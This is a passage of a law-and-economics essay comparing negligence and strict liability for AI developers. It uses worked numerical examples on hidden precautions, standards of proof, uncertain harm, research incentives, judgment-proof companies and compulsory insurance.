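The hidden precaution is a yes-or-no choice, so the developer can err only by taking too little of it. Most care comes in degrees, and a developer that fears a mistaken verdict may take too much. Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) is the usual reference for this result, which their 1985 working paper derives.

Let π(x) be the chance that a court holds the developer liable after an accident when it has spent x on care. The developer's expected cost is x + π(x)p(x)h. Of the dollar of expected harm that one more dollar of care prevents at the best level, x*, the developer would have paid only a share π(x*). But the extra dollar also makes a court less likely to blame it for the accidents that still happen. Restated in terms of care, Calfee and Craswell's condition for going beyond x* is

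−π′(x*)p(x*)h > 1 − π(x*),

where π′ is the change in the chance of liability for each extra dollar of care, a negative number. The right-hand side is the chance of escaping liability anyway, which tempts the developer to do less. The left-hand side is the value of looking more careful, which pushes it to do more. Calfee and Craswell show that developers can overdo care even if courts aim at exactly the right standard and are as likely to err on the lenient side as on the harsh one.

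In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause a loss of 100. Due care is moderate care, the level with the lowest total cost. Courts misjudge the level of care by one step 33% of the time in each possible direction, and by two steps 5% of the time.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Accident probability | Total social cost | Chance of liability after an accident | Injurer's expected cost |
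|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 62% | 9.3 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 33% | 6.3 |
| High | 5 | 9% | 14 | 5% | 5.45 |

The injurer chooses high care. Moving from moderate to high care costs 2 and reduces expected harm by only 1, but it leaves a margin for error, because a court that mistakes high care for moderate care will still find the injurer careful. Shavell points out that high care remains the cheapest choice even if courts are considerably more likely to overrate care than to underrate it.

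The same developer can therefore spend too much on care where a little more effort visibly helps it in court, such as writing a longer test report, and too little on care that hardly affects the verdict. Its safety spending could look about right on average even if the mix was badly wrong.

Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, think that economists have paid too much attention to changes in effort. When the law becomes less certain, a firm that was already at its best level of compliance gains little by adjusting, so it adjusts only slightly. It loses much more from the greater risk of being found in breach. They use this to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and will accept stricter ones to get them. But the argument concerns firms that were already complying with a standard. It is no reassurance about precautions that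 no court examines, because the developer's best response there is to take none.

### How much proof a court should demand

A court can change q and e by changing its standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be for a claim to succeed. American and English courts use the preponderance of the evidence in civil cases, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. In a 1926 decision that Fluet quotes, a Vermont court held that this is enough "though the scales drop but a feather's weight". Courts in continental Europe require more convincing evidence.

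Demougin and Fluet (2002), in *Preponderance of Evidence*, find that the common-law standard of proof, together with the ordinary rules on what evidence courts may hear, gives injurers the strongest possible incentive to take care. This holds even when one side has better access to the evidence and the parties distort what they present. One would expect both problems when most of the evidence is inside the developer's company.

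To see where the result comes from, suppose in the running example that an investigation after an accident produces damaging, mixed or reassuring evidence about the hidden precaution. The figures are invented. Holding the developer liable on one kind of evidence raises q by the chance of seeing that evidence when the precaution was missing, and raises e by the chance of seeing it when the precaution was taken. The last column multiplies these chances by 12 and 6, as in the formula above.

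| Evidence after an accident | Chance if the precaution was missing | Chance if the developer took it | Effect on the incentive of imposing liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging | 50% | 10% | +$5.4m |
| Mixed | 30% | 40% | +$1.2m |
| Reassuring | 20% | 50% | −$0.6m |

The incentive to take the hidden precaution is strongest when the court holds the developer liable on damaging or mixed evidence and clears it on reassuring evidence. The precaution then saves the developer $6.6 million in damages. A court applying a preponderance standard would follow this rule if it treated the accident itself as evidence. Accidents are twice as likely without the hidden precaution, so an accident with mixed evidence suggests that the precaution was missing, even though careful developers produce mixed evidence more often than careless ones. A court that looked only at the records would clear the developer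 on mixed evidence, and the saving would fall to $5.4 million.

Real courts treat an accident as proof of carelessness only in some circumstances, and the example also shows why they might hesitate. Under the standard that gives the strongest incentive, the court wrongly condemns half of the careful developers that have accidents. Under a higher standard that required damaging evidence, it would condemn only 10% of them, and the $5.4 million a developer saves by taking care would still be ample incentive for a precaution costing $3 million. A $5.8 million precaution would also be worth taking, since it prevents $6 million of harm, but the higher standard would not give developers enough incentive to take it. *Deterrence versus Judicial Error* (Demougin and Fluet, 2005) suggests that the higher standard in continental Europe may reflect a compromise between incentives and mistaken verdicts.

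The strongest incentive can also be too strong when care comes in degrees. In Fluet's model, the court knows what due care is but has only imperfect evidence of what the injurer did. If the evidence is good enough, some standard of proof leads to the best level of care. Under that standard, the court finds negligence only when inadequate care is more likely than due care by a sufficient margin. Finding negligence when inadequate care is only slightly more likely leads to too much care. In Fluet's model, the margin is right when an outsider who knows the injurer won, but hasn't seen the evidence, would have as their best guess that the injurer took due care and no more.

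If the evidence is too poor, no such margin exists. Strict liability, which holds the injurer liable after every accident, is then the only way to produce the best care. Fluet's result is a better guide to hidden care than the simple contrast between care that courts can and cannot see, because it makes the choice of rule depend on the quality of the evidence. It may still overstate how well negligence works, since a real court would also have to work out what due care is for a technology it does not know well.

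Later papers qualify these results. *Rules of proof, courts, and incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2008) finds that courts and injurers can also settle into an inefficient pattern under the common-law rules. Clear guidelines on who bears the burden of proof help them avoid it, and so would letting courts investigate more actively. Deffains and Fluet (2012) find that when injurers care what the public will conclude from a finding of fault, a standard of proof above preponderance produces the most compliance. That could matter for an AI company whose customers and employees pay attention to its safety record.

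### Spending on precautions that show

A developer can also change the evidence by spending money on things that will look good in court. Shavell describes a doctor who listens carefully to a patient's heart after exercise but fears that a court will not believe that this happened. The doctor may also order an electrocardiogram, which adds nothing medically but leaves a record.

Suppose an outside firm charges $1 million for a report confirming that the developer took the hidden precaution. A developer that skipped the precaution cannot get the report. The report prevents no accidents, but it cuts the chance of a court wrongly finding the developer negligent to 10%. Whether the report is wasteful depends on what the developer would have done without it.

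If q is 60% and e is 50%, the developer takes the hidden precaution even without the report. It still buys the report, because doing so lowers its expected cost with both precautions from $10 million to $8.6 million. This adds $1 million to the social cost without changing the developer's level of care. If q and e are both 40%, the developer would skip the hidden precaution without the report, because its expected cost is $8.8 million with the visible precaution alone and $9.4 million with both. With the report, taking both costs it $8.6 million, so it takes both. The social cost falls from $16 million to $14 million, including the price of the report. Safety paperwork is therefore worth paying for when it makes real care provable and changes what the developer does.

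Precautions also compete for staff and time. Suppose the developer had time for only one of its two precautions before a release, and the hidden one cost $1 million instead of $3 million. The hidden precaution would be the better choice, with a total cost of $15 million compared with $16 million for the visible one. Under negligence, the developer would still choose the visible one, because a court that required the tests would not hold it liable if it had run them. Under strict liability, it would choose the hidden one.

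A court that knows developers skip hidden care could require more of the care it can see. Suppose that a second round of tests would cost $5 million and remove the same six points of risk as the hidden precaution, but would add nothing if that precaution were already in place. A fully informed court would not require the tests, since the hidden precaution achieves the same reduction for $3 million. A court that cannot verify the hidden precaution should require them, because they prevent $6 million of expected harm. The developer would comply, and the social cost would fall from $16 million to $15 million, which is still $2 million more than under strict liability.

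### What strict liability still requires

Strict liability moves the decision about hidden care to the developer, so the result can be only as good as the developer's judgement. If managers believe that giving staff more time would cut the accident probability by two points instead of six, they expect it to save $2 million in damages and will not spend $3 million on it. They may also have trouble seeing whether their staff take care. Shavell, writing about employers generally, argues that a company will make its employees take enough care if it can observe and control that care. Otherwise it has to rely on penalties such as dismissal after something goes wrong, and these are usually too small compared with the harm an employee could cause. Strict liability therefore works best for care that managers can observe but courts cannot.

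Victims also take precautions that courts cannot observe. A court may be able to check whether a hacked company had installed its software updates, but not how alert its security staff were. Under strict liability with a defence for the victim's carelessness, the company receives full compensation if it took the precautions the court can check, so it has little financial reason to take the others. Fluet proves that when care by both sides matters and courts cannot avoid mistakes, neither simple negligence nor this form of strict liability leads both sides to take the best care. A rule under which the court examines both sides' conduct can do so, but only if the evidence about each side is good enough. The problem matters less when the victim could have done almost nothing to prevent the accident, such as one caused by a malicious package in a trusted software registry.

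The victim must also still prove causation and the size of the harm. Shavell expressly leaves causation aside when he argues that strict liability leads injurers to take every worthwhile precaution. Yet an AI system's part in an accident may be as hard to trace as the care its developer took. Suppose victims can identify the developer and prove causation in only 40% of accidents. The developer's expected damages under strict liability are then 40% of the expected harm. Its total cost would be $8 million with neither precaution, $8.8 million with the visible one, $8.6 million with the hidden one and $9.4 million with both. The developer therefore takes neither precaution, and the social cost rises to $20 million.

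Negligence works better here. If victims prove causation equally often, a developer that takes neither precaution expects to pay $8 million in damages. It can avoid all of that by spending $4 million on the visible precaution, so it does, and the social cost stays at $16 million. In this example, the developer takes the visible precaution under negligence as long as victims can prove causation in more than 20% of accidents, while strict liability needs more than 50% to produce either precaution. The comparison somewhat favors negligence, because victims under that rule must also connect their loss to the developer's carelessness. But it shows that strict liability's advantage depends on care being harder to prove than causation.

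Courts could restore the incentive under strict liability by awarding damages greater than the harm. With a 40% chance of a successful claim, damages of $250 million for a $100 million accident would make expected damages equal expected harm, and the developer would take both precautions. This would require the court to know how often victims fail to bring a successful claim and how large the harm was, and the developer to be able to pay.

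## When the size of the harm is uncertain

The running example assumes a harm of exactly $100 million, but nobody would know that figure when the developer was choosing its precautions. A malicious package might run on fifteen computers or fifteen million. A court can also get the figure wrong, and the effect depends on whether it makes the mistake when setting the standard of due care or when setting damages.

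### Losses the developer cannot predict

Suppose that an accident has an 80% chance of causing $25 million of harm and a 20% chance of causing $400 million. The average is still $100 million. A strictly liable developer with neither precaution expects to pay

20% × (80% × $25m + 20% × $400m) = $20 million,

the same as before. Its other expected costs do not change either, so it still takes both precautions. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral injurer has the right incentives whenever its expected damages equal the expected harm. Polinsky, in *Optimal Liability When the Injurer's Information About the Victim's Loss is Imperfect*, points out that the standard result assumes an injurer who knows the victim's loss before acting. A developer that knows only the average makes the best choice it can with that knowledge, though it might do better if it knew more.

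The developer must, however, expect to pay for the rare large loss in full. If courts limited damages to the typical $25 million, the developer would take neither precaution, because taking neither would cost it $5 million and taking both would cost $8.5 million. American and English courts similarly limit liability by refusing damages for harm that the injurer could not reasonably have foreseen. Shavell finds that these cases mostly involve freak accidents.

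He warns against extending the idea to accidents that are merely unlikely, because any accident is unlikely if someone describes it in enough detail. It isn't strange for a driver to hit a neighbour's fence, but it is very improbable that he will hit it at 4:23 on a Tuesday and break the eighteenth to twenty-seventh pickets. Expected harm is the sum of many such events, so a developer excused from liability for each of them would never be liable at all. Likewise, the exact route by which a model leaves a test environment may surprise everyone, even if some kind of escape was quite likely.

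Shavell allows an exception for kinds of accidents that the injurer never thought of. The prospect of paying for such an accident cannot have affected the injurer's precautions, so removing liability for it does not weaken the incentive to take them. But injurers could then pretend not to have thought of an accident, and they would have less reason to think ahead. The second problem could be serious for a technology whose ways of failing are still being discovered.

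### When accurate damages are worth having

If the developer cannot predict whether an accident will cause $25 million or $400 million in harm, the court does not need to measure which it was. A flat award of $100 million would give the developer exactly the same incentive as an award equal to the actual harm. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, conclude that accurate measurement has no social value to the degree that injurers do not know the harm when they choose their precautions.

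Accuracy does matter if the developer can tell before release which of its models could cause only the smaller loss. For those models, neither precaution is worth its cost, since the visible one would prevent $2 million of harm for $4 million and the hidden one $1.5 million for $3 million. For the others, both are worthwhile. With a flat award, the developer takes both precautions every time, and the social cost averages $13 million. With accurate awards, it takes them only for the more dangerous models. The social cost is then $5 million for a less dangerous model and $31 million for a more dangerous one, or $10.2 million on average.

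In this example, accurate damages therefore save $2.8 million per release. Kaplow, in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, adds that greater accuracy is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the added legal cost. Accidents would follow about 17% of releases, so accuracy would be worth up to roughly $16 million per case. The parties have no reason to limit their spending to the socially right amount, though. Kaplow and Shavell note that litigants usually gain by spending money on proof of damages whether or not the better figure has any social value. Shavell would rather have courts estimate uncertain items with a simple formula than leave them out or let the parties litigate them.

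All of this assumes that the developer's estimate of the average harm is roughly correct. Franzoni observes in *Efficient Liability Law When Parties Genuinely Disagree* that injurers under strict liability decide how much care to take based on their own beliefs about the risk. If managers wrongly believe that an accident would cost $40 million on average, they will take neither precaution, even though the court would make the developer pay $100 million. A well-informed court applying negligence could do better by requiring at least the precaution it can observe.

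### A court that misjudges harm when it sets due care

The same mistake by a court does matter under negligence. If the court believes that the expected loss from an accident is $40 million, it finds that the visible precaution prevents $3.2 million of harm at a cost of $4 million, and that the hidden one prevents $2.4 million at a cost of $3 million, so it requires neither. The developer then takes neither, pays nothing after an accident, and leaves society with a cost of $20 million. The court may discover at trial that the real loss was $100 million, but it awards no damages because the developer met its standard of care.

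Under strict liability with accurate damages, the developer still takes both precautions and the social cost is $13 million.

Overestimating the harm is also a problem. Suppose a third precaution, easy for a court to see, would cost $5 million and cut the accident probability from 6% to 4%. It would prevent only $2 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth taking. A court that put the harm at $300 million would think the precaution prevents $6 million and would require it. If the court could also see the other two precautions, the developer would take all three, since complying would again be cheaper than paying for accidents. The social cost would rise to $16 million.

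This waste has a limit. If the third precaution cost more than $6 million, the developer would do better to ignore the standard and pay for its accidents. Shavell points out that an injurer in this position is in effect strictly liable, and so returns to the best level of care.

### Judging care after the accident

A court can also misjudge the probability of an accident, even when it knows exactly how large the harm was. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. This can affect negligence cases because the jury always knows that the accident happened.

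Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants considered, in a mock hearing, whether a city should pay for a flood precaution. Others saw parallel evidence in a mock trial set after a flood. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but a majority of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

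In the running example, jurors might know the harm was $100 million but believe the third precaution would have cut the accident probability by six points instead of two. They would value it at $6 million, find its absence negligent, and produce the same $16 million result as a court that tripled the harm. The bias could also offset an underestimate of the harm, though not reliably. A court that put the harm at $40 million but doubled the effect of every precaution would value the visible one at $6.4 million and rightly require it.

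Strict liability avoids the problem of hindsight bias because the jury does not judge care. Under negligence, hindsight bias may make jurors quicker to suspect carelessness, but it does not make up for missing evidence about care the court cannot observe. A victim who cannot prove carelessness should still lose.

### Damages that fall short of the harm

Strict liability does worse when the mistake is in the damages. Let d be the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay after an accident for which it is liable. If every victim recovers 60% of the loss, or if 60% of accidents lead to full recovery, d is 0.6. Shortfalls of both kinds multiply, so if victims recover after 60% of accidents and courts count 70% of the harm, d is only 0.42.

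Courts leave out part of the harm for several reasons. Shavell notes that courts usually do not compensate distress without a physical injury, and that awards for the death of a young child are small, partly because these awards reflect the parents' lost financial support. Some victims never sue because they cannot identify who hurt them or because suing would cost more than they could recover. If a leak costs a million people $100 each, the harm is $100 million, but hardly anyone has a claim worth bringing alone.

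Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars is

20d with neither precaution,

4 + 12d with the visible one,

3 + 14d with the hidden one,

7 + 6d with both.

Taking both precautions is cheapest for the developer when d is above 0.5, and taking neither is cheapest when d is below it. Each precaution prevents twice as much harm as it costs, so the developer has to bear at least half the harm before either is worth taking.

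Suppose that under negligence the court requires the visible precaution and cannot verify the hidden one. A developer that takes the visible precaution pays $4 million and owes nothing. One that takes neither expects to pay $20d million, so complying is cheaper when d is above 0.2.

| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay | Precautions and social cost under strict liability | Precautions and social cost under negligence | Better rule |
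|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5, up to full damages | Both, $13m | Visible only, $16m | Strict liability |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | Neither, $20m | Visible only, $16m | Negligence |
| Below 0.2 | Neither, $20m | Neither, $20m | No difference |

These thresholds are the same as when victims could not always prove causation, because the developer responds to how much it expects to pay, not to why it pays less.

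Errors in valuing the harm don't change the developer's precautions unless they cross a threshold. A court could undervalue the harm by 40% and a strictly liable developer would still take both precautions. Polinsky and Shavell use a similar point to defend basing damages on the victim's harm instead of the injurer's gain. In their example, someone fails to take a $1,000 precaution and causes $10,000 of harm. If damages are based on the harm, the precaution is still worth taking even when the court makes a fairly large error. Even a slight underestimate would make skipping the precaution profitable if damages were based on the $1,000 saved.

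The middle row of the table depends on the court awarding damages for the whole accident. Suppose instead that a developer without the visible precaution pays only for the accidents that the precaution would have prevented. Its expected damages are then 8d instead of 20d, so it complies only if d is above 0.5, and negligence no longer has any advantage.

A court can also make negligence less effective by requiring more precautions. If the court could observe both precautions and required both, compliance would cost $7 million, and the developer would comply only if d were above 0.35. If d were 0.3, the developer would take neither precaution, but it would run the tests if the court required only those.

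### Prices and sanctions

The general principle comes from Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is what someone pays for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a punishment for doing something forbidden. Living Economics, summarising the article, compares a parking ticket, which many drivers treat as the cost of a convenience, with the penalty for drunk driving, which rises for repeat offenders because the law wants nobody to do it. A sanction makes a person's costs jump suddenly when they cross into forbidden behaviour, while a price creates no such jump.

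Under strict liability, a developer pays for the accidents it causes, so it takes a precaution only if damages are high enough to make it worthwhile. In the running example, the visible precaution lowers the developer's expected cost from $20 million to $16 million, and adding the hidden one lowers it to $13 million. Under negligence, its expected cost drops from $20 million to $4 million as soon as it meets the standard, so complying would be worthwhile even if damages were far too low.

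Excessive damages also do more harm under strict liability than under negligence. If courts awarded three times the harm, the wasteful third precaution would cost a strictly liable developer $5 million and save it $6 million in damages, so the developer would take the precaution. Under negligence, a developer that already met a correct standard would gain nothing by doing more.

A price therefore has to be about right, while a sanction only has to be large enough, provided that the law forbids the right things. According to the Living Economics summary, Cooter advises setting a price when officials can best observe an activity's social cost and private parties know its benefits best. A sanction suits activities for which the community already has a sound standard of behaviour.

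By this test, different AI accidents call for different rules. In the *Indiana Harbor* case, the cost of the clean-up was much easier to establish than whose carelessness had caused the leak. The same would be true of a break-in that left a company with large repair bills after a model failed for reasons few outsiders understand, which favours a price. A leak of private conversations is closer to the opposite case, because the harm is hard to value in money but most people would agree that the developer should have encrypted the files.

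### Raising damages when many victims never recover

Shavell's general formula sets damages at the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. The earlier award of $250 million for a $100 million accident, which made up for victims who could not prove causation, follows this formula. Lawyers usually call damages above the harm punitive, but here the extra amount is meant only to make the injurer's average payment equal the harm.

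The correction requires an accurate estimate of how often injurers escape liability. The $250 million award is right if victims succeed after 40% of accidents. If they succeed after 80%, the developer expects to pay $200 million per accident, twice the harm, and has a reason to take precautions that cost more than they are worth. If they succeed after only 15%, it expects to pay $37.5 million and takes neither precaution.

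Juries would need help with this. Cooter (1998) argues in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* that social norms are a better guide to whether a defendant deserves punitive damages than to how large they should be. He wants juries to receive precise instructions that base the amount on deterrence.

A multiplier does much less under negligence. It can restore the visible precaution if d has fallen below 0.2, but no multiplier will induce the hidden one, because a developer that has run the required tests owes no damages to multiply.

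### A developer that dislikes risk

The analysis so far assumes that the developer cares only about its average costs. A risk-averse developer would pay extra to avoid uncertainty, so a 6% chance of paying $100 million is worse for it than a certain $6 million bill. Under strict liability, it bears that risk even when it has taken both precautions. Under negligence, a careful developer avoids liability, and the victims bear the risk instead.

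Lando argues in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule* that negligence may be the better rule under idealized conditions when the parties are risk averse, because a careful injurer has no liability to insure against. This argument is weaker when courts cannot observe care. In the running example, strict liability saves $3 million per release by leading the developer to take the hidden precaution. Negligence would be better only if bearing the risk cost the developer over $3 million more than it would cost the victims. That seems unlikely if the developer is a large company and the victims are individuals or small firms without insurance. It is more plausible if the victims are thousands of people who each lose a little.

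*On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) found that insurance narrows the difference between the rules, but insurance also changes the incentive to take care. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that a risk-averse injurer without insurance may take too much or too little care under strict liability. With fairly priced insurance whose premium depends on the injurer's care, the injurer chooses the best level of care given what it knows. Setting such a premium requires the insurer to observe the care that the court cannot.

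Shavell notes that the damages multiplier also need not be as high as his formula implies when a developer is risk-averse, because the developer will respond to the threat of a large award more strongly than the award's average cost would suggest.

### Whether to study a risk

A developer can reduce its own uncertainty by doing research. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether liability rules give injurers enough reason to do so. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle restate his results, strict liability leads risk-neutral injurers to do the right amount of research. Under negligence, the result depends on how courts treat what the injurer knew.

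Suppose that a new model can do something its makers do not fully understand. There is a 90% chance that an accident would do no harm and a 10% chance that it would cause $400 million in harm. An evaluation costing $2 million would reveal which is true. Without it, the average harm from an accident is $40 million, neither precaution is worth taking, and the expected social cost is $8 million. With it, the developer can save both precautions for the case where the model is dangerous, which lowers the expected cost of care and accidents to 10% of $31 million, or $3.1 million. The developer should fund the evaluation because it saves society $4.9 million, more than the $2 million it costs.

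We first describe the developer's incentive assuming that the court can see both precautions and knows whether the developer ran the evaluation.

| Liability rule | Expected cost without the evaluation | Expected cost with the $2m evaluation | Most the developer would pay for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $8m | $5.1m | $4.9m |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | $0 | $2.7m | Nothing |
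| Negligence, judged by what the evaluation would have revealed | $7m | $2.7m | $6.3m |
| Negligence, with failure to evaluate itself counting as careless | $8m | $2.7m | $7.3m |

A strictly liable developer bears the whole social cost, so the evaluation is worth exactly as much to it as to society.

If the court judges the developer by what the developer actually knew, the developer is better off not knowing. Without the evaluation, due care requires no precautions and the developer owes nothing. With it, the developer has spent $2 million and faces a 10% chance of having to spend another $7 million on precautions. It would refuse even a free evaluation, because it would still risk having to spend the $7 million.

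If the court asks what the evaluation would have revealed, an uninformed developer protects itself by taking both precautions for $7 million. It would rather pay for the evaluation, which would probably let it avoid that expense. Jurors influenced by hindsight might unintentionally apply a similar standard, since they know that the model turned out to be dangerous.

Both this standard and the rule that treats a failure to evaluate as careless can produce too much research. If the evaluation cost $6 million, it would not be worth its cost to society, but the developer would buy it under either rule. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Kaplow and Shavell found the same tendency in a separate 1992 article. An injurer that learns about the risk and then takes due care escapes liability for the remaining accidents, so research is worth more to the injurer than to society.

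A court could correct this by first asking whether the evaluation was worth its cost, and expecting the developer to know the result only if it was. Shavell doubts that courts can do this reliably, because they would have to estimate how likely the research was to succeed, and how valuable success would have been, from what was known at the time. In his example, a drug company could have looked for a substitute without a harmful side effect. The company may not pursue this opportunity if it thinks no court will learn of it, and starting the research could create evidence that the opportunity existed.

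Under strict liability, a developer may also choose not to research the risk. If it expected to pay only a quarter of the harm, because few victims recovered or because it could not afford more, the evaluation would save it just $0.7 million, so it would not spend $2 million on it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that injurers who are risk averse and insured may also avoid research. Without the evaluation, the developer can pay a fixed premium of $8 million. With it, the developer will probably pay much less, but it may learn that its model is dangerous and have to pay $31 million for precautions and insurance. A sufficiently cautious developer would therefore skip the evaluation. They show that an insurer could remove this deterrent by charging everyone the same premium and giving a rebate to those who study the risk and find that they need more care.

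The rule that makes a failure to evaluate careless can also fail if a court can confirm that the developer ran an evaluation but cannot judge how thorough it was. Suppose a token test costs $0.1 million and always gives a reassuring result. It satisfies the court and spares the developer any further precautions, so the developer chooses it over the real evaluation, which would cost $2.7 million. The social cost is then $8.1 million instead of $5.1 million. Under strict liability with full damages, the developer would still pay for every accident after running the token test, so it would buy the real evaluation.

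## When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

A court can order a developer to pay $100 million, but it cannot collect that much from a company that has only $40 million. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to cover the damages it owes. Summers (1983) and Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects the incentive to take care. Under strict liability, a developer whose assets y are smaller than the harm h chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. It takes too little care because it treats every accident as if it did only y of damage.

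In the running example, a developer with $40 million can pay only 40% of the harm. It takes neither precaution under strict liability but still takes the visible one under negligence, as it does when damages fall short of the harm for other reasons. Shavell finds that under negligence, a party will take due care to avoid liability unless its assets are well below the harm.

Raising damages doesn't help when the developer can't pay more. If it can pay only $40 million, victims collect no more from a $250 million award than from a $40 million one.

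Strict liability also becomes worse at discouraging releases. The developer with $40 million expects a release without precautions to cost it $8 million and society $20 million. The developer will go ahead if the release is worth $10 million to it.

A company can be judgment-proof even if it could pay for the average accident. Suppose again that an accident has an 80% chance of causing $25 million of harm and a 20% chance of causing $400 million. A developer with $100 million in assets would pay the smaller loss in full but only a quarter of the larger one. It would pay $40 million on average, so under strict liability it again takes neither precaution.

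The risk of bankruptcy also gives a company a small reason to take more care. A dollar spent on care is a dollar it can't lose if an accident bankrupts it, so care costs it slightly less than it costs a company that could pay for the harm in full. Shavell puts the private cost of that dollar at 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident when the company spends x on care. At a 1% risk, the cost is 99 cents, a discount too small to matter for rare catastrophes.

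### A trillion dollars or five trillion

Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem as an argument against strict liability for AI. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. The cautious way carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage but is much more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to prefer the cautious release. Under negligence, the cautious release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, in which case the company would survive.

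To see how strong that incentive is, suppose the developer has $500 billion. Under strict liability, its expected loss is $5 billion whether or not it chooses the cautious release. Under negligence, choosing the cautious release saves it that $5 billion if a court would accept the release as due care. Even raising its chance of winning in court by ten percentage points would be worth $500 million, which supports Ramakrishnan's view that modest improvements matter when the potential liability is this large.

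But the incentive is also limited to $5 billion. If the riskier release would earn the developer an extra $6 billion, the developer will choose it under negligence too, even though it adds $40 billion to expected harm.

### Three safety regimes and a $200 billion accident

Ramakrishnan gives a second, more detailed example in which the limit matters more. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm and can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. The table adds the expected costs, in millions of dollars.

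| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Remaining risk | Total social cost | Developer's cost if liable for an accident | Developer's cost if not liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 10 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one because, at $60 million, it costs the developer the least.

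Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely the court's view of reasonable care tracks the reductions in risk. The figures support this only for the advanced regime. If the court sets due care there, the developer complies, because complying costs $50 million, while running the basic regime and accepting liability costs $60 million. If the court sets due care at the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, so the developer runs the basic regime and accepts liability instead. A court cannot change this by judging care more accurately, because even a developer with no safeguards expects to lose only $100 million.

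A court that applied the Hand formula correctly would therefore get a worse result than one that set a lower standard. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so the formula requires the comprehensive regime, and the developer chooses the basic one instead.

More assets would help under either rule. The next table gives the assets above which a developer would adopt each regime, assuming, for negligence, that the court sets due care at that regime.

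| Safety regime | Assets needed under strict liability | Assets needed under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1bn | $0.5bn |
| Advanced | $8bn | $4bn |
| Comprehensive | $37.5bn | $30bn |

With $5 billion, Ramakrishnan's developer falls in the range where negligence makes a difference.

All of this assumes that the court can tell a basic safety programme from an advanced one. Suppose it can confirm only that the developer had a programme. If it accepts either kind as due care, the developer runs the basic one for $10 million. If it accepts neither, the basic programme costs $60 million with liability included, compared with $75 million for the advanced one. The developer chooses the basic programme in either case, as it would under strict liability.

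Imperfect evidence is not much better. Let q now be the chance that the court condemns the basic regime after an accident, and e the chance that it wrongly condemns the advanced one. In millions of dollars, the developer expects to pay 10 + 50q with the basic regime and 50 + 25e with the advanced one. It chooses the advanced regime when

50q − 25e > 40.

If the court never blames a careful developer, q has to exceed 80%. If e is 40% or more, negligence liability is not enough even when the court always detects the basic regime. For a developer able to pay the full $200 billion, the condition is 2,000q − 1,000e > 40, so a detection rate just above 2% is enough if there are no wrongful findings. Limited assets therefore make the quality of the evidence far more important. Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when the developer is judgment-proof, but only for care that a court can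 verify, and much of a developer's safety work is hard to verify.

This also weakens Ramakrishnan's case for presuming carelessness when a model malfunctions badly. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer would still have some incentive to limit a catastrophe, because it would have a small chance of persuading the jury. But in the example, a developer sure to lose with the basic regime would choose the advanced one only if that gave it a better than 60% chance of winning.

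Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would weaken lawyers' influence inside a company. Under negligence, the general counsel can tell the leadership that following best practice offers some protection from ruin. Without that argument, businesspeople and programmers who may worry less about risk make more of the decisions. This seems plausible, although lawyers would have most reason to press for the precautions that look good in court.

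### How much AI developers could pay

Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a $20 billion bill, since that is about the most commercial insurers will cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, looked at the companies' finances in mid-2025 and thought it extremely unlikely that such a bill would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. It could plausibly bankrupt many of the start-ups. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the outcome would depend largely on whether investors were willing to put in more money after a disaster.

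A developer with a high valuation may still be unable to pay its victims. Most of a start-up's assets are intangible, such as algorithms and the knowledge of staff who can leave for a competitor, and may be worth little in a bankruptcy. A rich company can also put its riskiest work into a small subsidiary, as firms in other industries have done.

Trout nevertheless concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, and puts more weight on the race for market share and on companies' reluctance to pay for safety research that also benefits their rivals. But that conclusion partly reflects the choice of $20 billion. Even the four largest companies had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar accident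 would exceed what any of them had.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a developer pay in advance, through its premium, for accidents it could not otherwise afford. Suppose the law required the developer with $40 million to carry $100 million of cover, and its insurer could see whether it took each precaution. A fair premium would be $20 million with neither precaution and $6 million with both. The developer would then face the same costs as a solvent one under strict liability, so it would take both precautions.

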